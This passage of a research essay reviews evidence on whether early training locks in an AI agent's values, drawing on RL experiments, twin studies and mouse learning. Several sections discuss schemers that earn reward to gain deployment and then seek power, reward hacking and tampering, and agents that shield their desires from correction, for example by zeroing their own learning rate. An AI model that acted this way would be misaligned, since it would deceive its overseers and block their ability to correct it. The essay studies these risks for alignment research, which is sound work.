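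PPO changed the same model's support by no more than 2 points in either direction, even though the data now clearly favoured one side. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the stances moved further when they weakened it. The early stances survived in this case largely because of a setting the programmers had chosen.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in 2026. Most of the safety-related properties they examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it holds for other models or later versions of Gemini.

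Behaviour learned from rewards can outlast later training too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and caution, then trained it to give bad medical advice. They also trained a copy that had not been through reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On a test of health advice, scored from 0 to 1, the first model's score fell by 0.31 and the copy's by 0.35. On a general test of misaligned behaviour, the first model's score fell by only 0.08, while the copy's fell by 0.36.

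The harmful training therefore changed the behaviour it directly targeted in both models, but its effects spread much less in the model that had earlier been rewarded for good traits. It isn't clear that those rewards were responsible. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any kind of reinforcement learning might have made existing behaviour harder to change.

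### Which habits a reward amplifies

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose all their pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems, whatever the format.

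The models quickly came to use one format almost exclusively, usually the one in which they had been most accurate. One model with 150 million parameters first wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style. It was more accurate in the TinyGSM style and soon used that style for nearly all its solutions.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the outcome reversed. The new model started with a similar mix of formats and was still more accurate in the TinyGSM style, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below the first model's. The reward function was identical, so the difference in pretraining had changed which style the model settled on.

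Neither the starting frequencies nor the starting accuracies would have predicted this. In the toy models of competing actions, each action always earns the same average reward, but a language model can improve faster at one format than at another. The extra pretraining might have made OpenMathInstruct1 solutions easier to improve. The result also depended on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters came to favour ordinary language, although this had been its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. A smaller model with the same pretraining came to favour TinyGSM.

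Whether a model solves problems in code or in words is a difference in format, not in goals. The experiment is still useful evidence about goals because it shows that early training can affect which of several rewarded behaviours survives, and that the surviving behaviour need not be the one that received the most reward at the start.

Other experiments limit how far this account applies. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) measured how often a 1-billion-parameter model solved a mathematics problem at least once in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this figure when applied directly to the pretrained model, but lowered it when applied after supervised fine-tuning, as if the model had narrowed to a few approaches.

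In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. The effect of the rewards depended on the difficulty of the puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards reinforced good moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, the models came to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before.

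### What separates persistence from overwriting

Most of these results depend on whether the later training favoured one behaviour over another. Bob disappeared when his refusals earned no reward, and Cutoff-2025 disappeared when a rival began to earn more reward. Refusals under label B, the effects of documents under a format reward, and opinions under preferences about style all survived because the training did not favour an alternative. The clearest exception is the small model that settled on its less accurate format.

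A reward can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, each training step used 32 questions with eight attempts at each, so 500 steps gave 128,000 attempts. A behaviour tried once in a thousand attempts would appear about 128 times, which might well be enough for rewards to make it common. One tried once in ten million attempts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing at all.

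A small amount of early data can make a behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to hack their reward from supervised training in which as little as 1 per cent of the examples showed hacking. Conversely, if early training makes a desired behaviour too rare, a reward for it may never take effect. DPO avoids this problem because it trains the model on answers from a dataset, whether or not the model would have written them.

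In the toy models, longer training could reverse an early lead when a rival earned slightly more reward. There is less evidence that longer training would have changed the results above. With ordinary preference data, most of the stances that Bhatia and colleagues tracked had shifted almost as far as they ever would before training was half done. In OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on text about bad behaviour improved on the multiple-choice questions for part of the reinforcement learning and then got worse, so the gap was not closing steadily.

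The penalty for moving away from the starting policy also preserves behavior from earlier training. Zhao and colleagues found that when they made this penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language, which it otherwise stopped doing, and its accuracy changed little.

None of these experiments swapped the order of two stages, but this would be easy to do with the model of Alice and Bob. Experimenters could reward one copy for correct answers under label A and then under label B, and train a second copy in the opposite order. Both copies would have the same reward function and questions. By the end of its first stage, the first copy would nearly always answer as Alice, who refuses under label B. If all eight attempts at a question are refusals, GRPO, like RLOO, makes no update. The first copy could then keep answering as Alice indefinitely, and the second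 as Bob.

This would be lock-in caused by order, but it would happen only if the first stage had almost eliminated the alternative. If the model still gave a few answers as Bob, or a few correct answers as Alice under label B, that could be enough to restart learning. If training mixed the two labels from the beginning, the model would probably learn to answer correctly under both, as Alice under one and as Bob under the other.

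## Whether people and animals keep the values they learn early

People also learn in stages, first in a home they didn't choose and later, as adults, in surroundings they partly choose. Byrnes compares an artificial agent to a child who leaves home, assuming that what people learn early mostly gives way to what works for them as adults. Researchers have studied this in people far longer than in machines. They can't restart a person's life with the same genes and a different childhood, so they study identical twins as the nearest substitute.

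### Two accounts of growing up

Byrnes, who treats innate drives as the brain's reward function, contrasts two accounts of how people grow up. In "continuous learning", people keep adjusting to whatever satisfies their innate drives in their current surroundings. In "learn-then-get-stuck", they form habits and preferences in childhood and keep them for life.

Suppose a naturally talkative girl learns to keep quiet because her parents scold her for chatting at dinner. At 30, she has friends who enjoy her stories. By then she is talkative again on the first account, but still quiet on the second.

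Byrnes thinks, for empirical reasons, that the first account is the general rule, but he accepts that the second is sometimes right. He also argues that parents have little control over what a child finds rewarding. They may praise a child a few times a day, and the child may not enjoy the praise. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded as soon as each one occurs, perhaps thousands of times a day, and the parents can't see it.

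Adults could therefore show few traces of their upbringing either because its lessons faded or because they never learned those lessons as children. Only fading would support the view that people keep learning values rather than getting stuck with early ones.

### What twin studies measure

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, the variation in a trait has three parts: A for genes, C for the home that siblings share, and E for everything else, including errors in the test. The correlations between twins are then

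identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: ½A + C

Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports these figures from 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs:

| Trait | Correlation, identical | Correlation, fraternal | Genes (A) | Shared home (C) | Everything else (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.59 | 0.40 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
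| Self-directedness | 0.52 | 0.36 | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| Novelty seeking | 0.45 | 0.14 | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.11 | 52% | 0% | 48% |

For cooperativeness, A is 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38, which leaves 0.21 for C. The same calculation for novelty seeking gives a C of −0.17, which is impossible, so the model doesn't fit that trait. Byrnes reviews the field in *Heritability* and attributes this problem to genes that have an effect only in combination. Fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, so such effects make them much less alike than identical twins and push the estimate of C too low.

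Adoption studies don't have this problem, and Byrnes reports that they also usually find that the shared home has small effects on adults. He says roughly half the variation in adult traits is associated with genes and most of the rest with things that siblings don't share. The shared home has larger effects on traits measured in childhood. This difference is his best evidence that lessons from home fade, because it suggests that children learn something at home that no longer shows in adulthood.

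### Twins who grew up apart

The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart tests more directly whether growing up in the same home makes adults more alike. Bouchard, Segal and Lykken (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities*, describe 49 identical pairs who were separated at about four months old on average and met again at about 30. If a shared home has this effect, these twins should be less alike than identical twins who grew up together. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports that twins raised apart were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as twins raised together. It also attributes about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ to genes.

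Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, rejects the IQ result. He argues that the researchers relied on unsupported assumptions and largely overlooked cohort effects. Twins raised apart still live through the same events and fashions at the same age, which could make their attitudes similar for reasons other than genes. But so do twins raised together, so cohort effects alone wouldn't explain why a shared home seemed to add so little.

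Heritability estimates also depend on the statistical model. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes an analysis of IQ in ordinary and adoptive families. Comparing only identical and fraternal twins gave a heritability of 0.56. A fuller model, which allowed parents to pass on abilities culturally, gave 0.33 for genes and 0.27 for cultural transmission. The two heritability estimates differed partly because identical twins had more similar environments than fraternal twins did.

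Values in the everyday sense show a similar but looser pattern. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all published twin studies of human values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adults, genes accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in environmental concern, compared with an average of 34 per cent across all the traits studied.

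### Limits of the twin evidence

These studies compare a fairly narrow range of homes. Byrnes limits his conclusion to common middle-class ways of raising children in rich countries. He notes that adoption from a poor country into a rich one raises adult IQ, and he thinks extreme neglect could permanently change a person. He also accepts that identical twins raised in very different cultures would probably have quite different goals.

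A study within one country can't detect influences that affect everyone there. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, point out that twin studies find virtually no effect of shared environment on happiness but leave out differences between nations. Suppose happiness scores have a variance of 4 within every country and the countries' averages have a variance of 1. A twin study in any one country could correctly find no effect of shared environment, yet a fifth of the worldwide variation would come from where people live.

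If identical twins have a correlation of 0.5 on a trait that follows a bell curve, one twin scores above average and the other below it in a third of pairs, even though they share the same genes, home and birth date. Test error explains some of the difference, but even if it accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, about 28 per cent of pairs would still truly be on opposite sides of the average.

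Byrnes lists possible causes, including new mutations, random biological differences and luck, such as a friend who happens to introduce one twin to a future employer. Researchers have looked for effects of measurable factors, such as differences in how parents or teachers treat siblings, and have found none distinguishable from zero. Chance events in childhood could still have lasting effects that go in a different direction for each person. Twin studies would count those effects in E, along with the effects of recent events. These studies are therefore good evidence that ordinary differences between homes don't push adults in a consistent direction, but much weaker evidence that early experience has no lasting effect.

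### How adults change

Byrnes's other arguments are about how people change during their lives. He cites the swing in American opinion on same-sex marriage, which most Americans once opposed and most now support. Part of such a swing comes from younger people replacing older ones, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The spread of mobile phones is better evidence that adults change their habits, since people of all ages took them up. But a grandmother may start texting her family without changing what she values.

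Animals also unlearn what they have learned. A mouse learns to approach the smell of cheese if the smell regularly comes before cheese, but it soon loses interest if the cheese stops coming. Psychologists call this extinction. A value learner with a constant step size would do the same. Byrnes infers that what a mouse has learned depends mostly on its innate rewards and its current environment.

In real animals, extinction is less complete. Pavlov found that an extinguished response can return after a rest, so the animal must have kept something of the old association. An animal's past could still affect what it does in new circumstances, even if its current behaviour reveals little about that past.

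Byrnes also thinks that as adults move, change jobs and fall in love, they come across the ways of living that suit them, even if they didn't encounter these as children. An adult has had perhaps 200,000 waking hours in which to try being dishonest, vain or sociable and find out how each feels. He also points out that when people with depression stop enjoying their old pastimes, they lose the motivation to pursue them, however much they loved them as children. This is good evidence that motivation keeps changing with reward, at least for activities that people continue to try.

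### What people do keep

Regional accents often last a lifetime. Byrnes suspects that the part of the cortex responsible for them almost stops learning after childhood, much like an agent whose step sizes shrink too quickly.

He also reports that upbringing strongly affects people's religious affiliation and which political party they identify with, but has much less effect on how liberal or conservative they are. Children seem to adopt the affiliations of the people around them, and later settle on a position within those groups that suits their own temperament. According to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, some abnormal traits also show fairly strong effects of shared environment that last into adulthood.

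People can also go their whole lives without developing an interest because they never try the activity, which is an example of the lack-of-exploration trap. In a survey of one niche online community, 72 per cent of the members with exactly one sibling were the older child. Byrnes suggests that younger siblings copy their older siblings' mainstream hobbies and have less time to find unusual ones. If this untested explanation is right, a small difference in who people grow up with affects what they spend years doing.

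### Trapped priors

Some childhood phobias also last, so a person may still fear dogs after meeting hundreds of harmless ones. One proposed explanation is a trapped prior, which is an expectation that distorts a person's experiences so much that no experience can correct it.

A strong expectation slows learning from contrary evidence but doesn't by itself prevent it. Suppose a woman expects an encounter with a dog to be 9 out of 10 for danger, and the dog's behaviour merits a 1. If her perception is 80 per cent expectation and 20 per cent evidence, the encounter feels like a 7.4. If she then moves her expectation halfway towards what she felt, it drops to 8.2, and after ten such encounters it is down to about 3.8.

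A fear of dogs can persist through friendly encounters if the fear itself makes them feel worse than the person expected. Suppose that any expectation above 5 sets off a panic attack, which feels like an 8 whatever the dog does, and that an encounter without panic feels like a 0. After each encounter, the person's expectation moves halfway to what he felt. A man who starts at 6 panics and moves to 7, then 7.5 and 7.75. A man who starts at 4 stays calm and moves to 2, then 1. Their expectations grow further apart even though both men meet the same friendly dogs in the same order.

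This also suggests why therapists often start with photographs. If a photograph is too mild to cause panic, each calm session might lower the first man's expectation by a tenth, from 6 to 5.4 and then to 4.9. He can then meet a real dog without panicking and unlearn the rest of his fear through ordinary experience. Intense exposure also helps some people, perhaps because panic wears off in a long session, so not every phobia works like this example.

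In Byrnes's terms, the frightened man's value function is accurate, because he expects to feel awful near dogs and he does. The reward has changed, because his learned fear now helps produce the bad feeling. An artificial agent couldn't get stuck in this particular way if its reward code ignored the agent's own fear, but it could if programmers built the reward partly from the agent's learned predictions.

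### The first outcome in a choice experiment

Psychologists can isolate the effect of early experience more easily over minutes than over decades. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 200 students repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons. Each student played 12 blocks of 100 choices, with new payoffs in each block. Within a block, the safe button always paid the same amount, while the risky button randomly paid a high or a low amount that averaged about the same as the safe payoff. Students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

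Students chose the risky button 47 per cent of the time in the rest of the block if their first press of it paid the high amount, and 31 per cent if it paid the low amount. The difference was still statistically significant on the hundredth choice (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 22 percentage points). The first payoff was random, so personality can't explain the gap.

Shteingart and colleagues compared the students' choices with the predictions of two versions of Q-learning. The standard version, fitted to those choices, predicted that the students would press the risky button 40 per cent of the time, whichever payoff they got first. In the second version, the first payoff completely replaces the starting value, and each later payoff moves the value only partway towards itself. This version predicted 47 and 32 per cent for the two possible first payoffs, very close to what the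 students did.

The first payoff's direct weight should fade quickly in the second version too. With a step size of 0.4, which fitted the students' average choices well, the weight falls to 8 per cent after five more tries. The first payoff can affect behaviour for much longer because students who get a low one try that button less. When the researchers simulated students who could also see what the other button would have paid, the gap shrank from 16 points to 5. Most of the lasting effect therefore seems to be a hot stove effect, started by an unusually strong first impression.

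Their model predicts that the effect eventually disappears and that it is largest when the two buttons are equally good. The buttons were roughly equal here, so the students lost almost nothing by keeping a mistaken preference. Brown and Young's agents also lost almost nothing by continuing to prefer blue diamonds.

Good first impressions can outlast bad ones. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals*, people received advice from an honest adviser and a dishonest one, who later switched roles. Participants began to trust the newly honest adviser, but their trust in the newly dishonest one did not fall significantly. They dealt with both advisers throughout, so they couldn't avoid the evidence that corrected their bad impression.

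### Mice that learned one task in different ways

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 mice over several weeks. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. On some trials the screen was blank, and either turn earned water half the time. The researchers kept the task and the reward the same from the first day, so any change in a mouse's behaviour came from learning.

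Thirty mice reached at least 70 per cent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. In the first days they ignored the pattern, and many favoured one side. That early bias predicted how they solved the task weeks later. Mice that began by favouring the right tended to learn to turn right when they saw a pattern on the right and left when they didn't, making little use of patterns on the left. Mice that began by favouring the left tended to do the reverse, and mice with little bias learned to use the patterns on both sides.

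All three strategies reached similar accuracy, because each trial had at most one pattern, and not seeing it on one side was nearly as informative as seeing it on the other. The differences in strategy often persisted as training went on. They also appeared in the release of dopamine, a brain chemical that signals errors in predicted reward, in one part of the striatum. In mice that relied on the right-hand pattern, only that pattern triggered dopamine release, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. Mice that performed equally well had therefore learned different internal predictions from the same reward.

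The study recorded only weeks of training, and the researchers' explanation implies that the differences could eventually disappear. They modelled the mice with a small neural network that passes through saddle points, where learning almost stops although a better solution exists. One-sided strategies are saddle points in this model. The best solution uses both sides, and a network that trains for long enough should reach it from any of the three strategies. Some simulated learners stayed near an early saddle point throughout, much like the ten mice that never learned the task.

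It is less certain that early experience caused the biases. Liebana and colleagues attribute them to both chance imbalances in early rewards and an innate preference for one side, such as handedness. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) trace differences between individuals to dopamine responses that existed before training (*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*). Experimenters could separate these causes by randomly assigning each mouse a more rewarding side for the first few sessions, then returning every mouse to the ordinary task.

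The mice all wanted water but used different methods to get it. Those methods could lead them to behave differently in a new situation. If patterns appeared on both sides at once, the first group would presumably turn right and the second left, even though both groups had learned from the same reward.

### From twins to machines

If identical twins become similar adults, one explanation is that they have the same innate reward function and that it largely determines what people come to want. But twins also share genes that affect learning. These genes could influence how fast twins learn, how curious they are and, as Byrnes accepts, which patterns each part of the cortex picks up most easily. Two artificial agents can have identical reward code but completely different networks and learning algorithms. No two people have the same drives but are unrelated in every other way, so we can't infer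 from twin studies how similar such agents would become.

Genes can also affect people by changing how others treat them. *Heritability* repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Red-haired twins raised in different towns there would both do badly on IQ tests because both were mistreated, and a twin study would count the effect as genetic. Two copies of an agent would lack this source of similarity if their programmers trained them in very different simulated worlds.

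Continued learning can also be too slow to replace early habits. Suppose a way of life consists of 20 habits, each of which a person either has or lacks. Trying one combination a day, a person would need nearly 2,900 years to get through all of the roughly one million combinations. If each habit helps regardless of the others, the person can test them one at a time and finish in three weeks. But if some habits help only together, or only after years of practice, the person may never reach a better combination, even though nothing prevents them from trying it. For example, an adult who learned the violin as a child enjoys playing it today, while one who didn't would face years of unpleasant practice first. An artificial agent could get far more experience than a person, but it might also have far more possible behaviors to explore.

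## Whether an agent's values can be predicted from its reward code

Byrnes expects an agent's reward function and its eventual surroundings to matter much more than its early training. If he is right, someone who had read the reward code and understood the world the agent would live in could forecast most of what it would come to pursue. The argument against such a forecast has three premises and a conclusion:

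1. Several sets of learned values fit the same reward function on the experience an agent actually has.
2. The course of training selects among them.
3. Later training does not reliably undo the selection.
4. The reward code alone therefore does not determine the agent's values.

Taken literally, the conclusion is hardly controversial. A robot rewarded for collecting cans will learn different things in an office and in a recycling plant, and Byrnes himself says that an agent's goals depend on its training environment as well as its reward function. The dispute is over whether two agents with the same code that end up in the same world could still pursue different things because their training histories differed. This stronger claim needs all three premises.

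### Different motives with the same rewards

The claim that several sets of values can fit one reward function is the best supported of the three. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider an AI model that learns to write programs. Its reward is the number of tests a program passes plus a score from another model that grades the work. At least three kinds of motive could lead it to earn as much reward as possible:

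- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as more paperclips in the world. It earns reward because developers deploy models that score well, and deployment would give it influence.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, which together lead to the same actions.

As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out, all of these motives produce the same behaviour in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A schemer would probably try to gain power, whereas some kludges would carry on much as they did in training.

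More varied training might leave fewer motives that the agent could end up with. A kludge has no motive suited to an unfamiliar kind of task, but a reward-seeker that understands the task can do well immediately, so each new task should strengthen the more general motive. With enough variety, only motives that track the reward everywhere would remain, and someone reading the reward code could work out what they were.

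However, varied training tasks alone can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both do whatever earns reward in every task. Developers would also need a situation where reward and influence conflict, such as a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, while a schemer that wanted to be deployed would have reason to refuse. Mallen and Shlegeris also think that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a kludge with one motive for each would be enough to earn reward. Several motives could therefore survive even quite broad training.

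### What reward does to an agent

The main support for the claim that training history selects among values comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. In 2022 he argued that most agents that learn from reward do not optimize for it. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates, but nothing in its training has made it care about updates, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. Predicting from the reward code that the robot would want button presses would therefore be wrong.

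Turner and Quintin Pope applied the same idea to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their theory, in which values are "shards", influences on decisions that activate in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Over time this produces an influence towards friendship. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes the programme's aim as explaining how agents' learned values relate systematically to their reinforcement schedules, meaning what they are rewarded for and when. According to the theory, an agent's history matters because reward can only strengthen thoughts the agent already has, and those thoughts depend on earlier rewards.

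Turner's argument is about agents that learn a policy directly. It applies less clearly to the kind of agent Byrnes describes, which chooses plans using a value function that learning continually adjusts towards the reward.

Turner has also withdrawn one step of the argument. He had reasoned that an agent could not come to seek reward early in training because it had not yet learned about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward, and it tampered in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence that it did not seek reward,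 because a model can seek reward without tampering. Turner also accepts that nobody can yet reliably test why a model took a particular action.

Mallen and Shlegeris list several factors other than training history that might also select an agent's values, including a tendency for networks to learn motives that are simple to represent or quick to compute. If networks nearly always learned the simplest goal that fits the reward, as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents seemed to, there would be no path dependence. But predicting an agent's values would still require knowing which goals are simple for its network to represent.

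### Whether near-linear training makes order unimportant

In an online discussion with Turner, another researcher argued that the order of training data should matter little because large networks change in a nearly linear way as they learn. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains the underlying idea. A network is a function f of two things, its weights w and an input x. If training moves the weights only a small distance Δ from their starting point w₀, then

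f(x, w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, w₀) + Δ · ∇f(x, w₀)

The last term, ∇f(x, w₀), measures how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start of training. It doesn't change as the network learns, so the network behaves like a linear model with a huge number of features, all fixed from the start. A given piece of data therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction whenever it arrives. The post reports research by Mingard and colleagues in which models of this kind accounted for most of the good performance of large networks.

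Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect support. They tracked the predictions of many networks during training and found that all of them moved through the same small region of the space of possible predictions. Different architectures took distinguishable routes through it, but starting weights, training methods and most other factors had little effect on the route. However, these networks did not choose their own training data, and they might still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

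Training order can matter even in a nearly linear system. In a linear model, the direction of each update is fixed, but its size depends on the current error, which depends on what the model has already learned. Brown and Young's linear model of their maze agents produces order effects. They show that training the model fully on one object moves its values by the shortest route to a point where the values of that object's features add up to the target.

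The earlier example of a red diamond followed by a red cross had only two stages. The table adds two more.

| Stage | Object | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Red diamond | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | Red cross | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |

After stage 2, the agent prefers diamonds to crosses by 0.25 and values a red diamond at 1.25. This is above the target of 1, so stage 3 lowers the values of red and diamond. The preference halves with every further stage, and the values approach 2/3 for red and 1/3 for each shape. An agent that began with the red cross would approach the same values. In this linear model, order therefore affects the learned values when each object has one long stage, but the effect fades as training keeps alternating between the two objects.

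The researcher who made the argument had low confidence in it and thought it might be less true of reinforcement learning than of language models. That caution seems right, because even an agent with a perfectly linear network might never return to the situations that would correct its values.

### Desires that fit the reward too well

Whether later training undoes an early selection depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning that updates a brain-like AGI's beliefs from learning that updates its desires when rewards arrive. For example, a woman who hears that her favourite café has moved changes her beliefs, but if she goes there and the coffee is now horrible, she loses the desire to go back.

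The second kind of learning continually moves the agent's desires closer to the reward function. Byrnes calls this sculpting, and too much or too little of it causes problems.

With continued updating, the agent's desires fit the reward function more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward comes from people's ratings, an agent whose desires fitted it closely enough would see that it could threaten people to get high ratings. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The close fit does make the agent easier to forecast, because someone can read the reward function and work out which strategies would score highly. The forecast would still lack detail, just as someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can't name its next move.

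If programmers limit updates to an agent's desires, the agent has less chance to learn to exploit mistakes in its reward code. But its desires then depend on what it learned before the limits took effect, and they may be wrong in a different way. Byrnes uses "goal misgeneralization" for desires that go wrong for lack of updating, and "specification gaming" for desires that updating makes worse.

Stopping updates before the agent finds the mistakes in the reward works only if it has already learned the intended goal. Machine learning engineers do something similar when they stop training a network before it overfits. Byrnes doubts that an agent would usually learn the intended goal first. For example, an agent needs to understand what another person believes both to avoid misleading people and to avoid getting caught misleading them. He expects it to learn to avoid getting caught first, which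 would leave no good time to stop, because the person's annoyance at catching it is an immediate signal.

Byrnes finds selective limits more promising, and he thinks human compassion depends on one. In his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings mainly in their physical presence, and this learning pauses when they are absent. People can therefore still feel bad about harming a distant friend, even when no one would catch them. If the learning never paused, they might gradually learn that they suffer no unpleasant consequences for harming absent people.

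Developers often stop all learning when they deploy an agent. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) cite examples including AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, and programs that have steered high-altitude balloons. Later rewards will not correct anything such an agent has learned by the end of training. Behdin and colleagues argue that agents should keep learning wherever a reward signal is still available. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, already does this, with a new round of learning from its users' responses every one and a half to two hours.

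Continued learning would make two agents' values converge only if both were learning from similar worlds. Behdin and colleagues note that an agent can change the world it learns from, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Suppose one system starts by recommending cookery videos and another starts with football videos. Each could build an audience that likes what it already recommends, and the same reward code would then keep reinforcing different recommendations in the two systems.

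An early penalty could also have lasting effects even if the environment stays the same. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI model that tries one way of cheating early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, so it never finds a subtler version that would have earned more reward than honest work. They find this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and say that if it were strong, their forecasting method would not be much use.

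### Agents that avoid changing their values

The agents in the bandit examples missed corrective experience by accident, but a more capable agent might avoid it on purpose. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects that smoking would feel rewarding and that the reward would change what he wants.

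An agent can keep its desires from changing only if it understands how it learns and can foresee how an experience would affect them. It might then avoid certain places or refuse certain tasks. A software agent might also act more directly, by breaking into its own code and lowering the step size used to update its desires.

Byrnes thinks capable agents will tend to resist such changes by default, to protect their goals. He imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Somebody offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would abandon the campaign if he took it.

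This tendency isn't inevitable. People often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older, and an agent might have other desires that lead it to accept change. It might also want to prevent an update but be unable to.

Programmers would welcome such resistance if the agent already had good values when it began to resist, because it would protect those values from flaws in the reward function, but not if the agent had bad values that needed correcting. The order of training matters a great deal here because it helps determine which values the agent has when it becomes able to protect them.

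Turner used a similar case in his reply to the argument from near-linear training. In it, an agent comes to care about diamonds, then learns how its training works and sets its learning rate to zero. After that, no experience can change its values, however linear its network is. The example shows that order can matter in principle, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to gain such control over its training.

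### Why Byrnes calls path dependence the minor peril

Byrnes describes path dependence as the minor danger of limiting updates. If an agent locks in some of its own desires, which ones may depend on its network, its training environment and perhaps even its random seed. He still thinks people could make some useful guesses about the result. The problem arises mainly when the agent, rather than the programmers, decides what to lock in.

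He is more worried about concept extrapolation, the problem of how an agent applies a concept to situations unlike any it has met. Suppose programmers find the concept of human flourishing in an agent's world-model, give it a very high value and prevent any other desire from outweighing it. Because the programmers chose this desire, it doesn't depend on which desire the agent learned first. But a concept is a loose bundle of associations that change as the agent learns more.

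In familiar cases, the associations of flourishing, such as health, freedom and cheerfulness, mostly support the same judgment. They would conflict if a new technology made people more cheerful but less curious. A person would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. An agent without human social instincts would not have these feelings to guide it. According to Byrnes, it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

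He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they use their whole moral judgement, so the concept seems easy to extend to new cases.

One reader of Byrnes's post replied that language models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions, and that people learn much of their morality from culture rather than from instinct. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such questions aren't truly new to a language model. He admits he has no crisp argument for expecting the failures to be blatant.

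Concept extrapolation is a separate difficulty for forecasters. Someone could know every step of an agent's training, in order, and still not know how the agent would apply its concepts to a technology nobody has imagined yet.

### Whether good training can redeem a bad reward function

Byrnes thinks that no training environment can make up for a bad enough reward function, and that every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature so far is that bad, at least for AGI. Most depend only on what an agent visibly does or causes, so they can't penalise an undetected lie or theft.

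He reasons that the agent would keep learning after training. Even if lying was never rewarded in training, the agent would later come across lies in the real world that nobody detects and that bring it reward. The heritability evidence gives his view some further support, since it suggests that ordinary differences between homes have little consistent effect on adults. However, he does not think a good reward function is enough, and says programmers would still have to design a suitable training environment.

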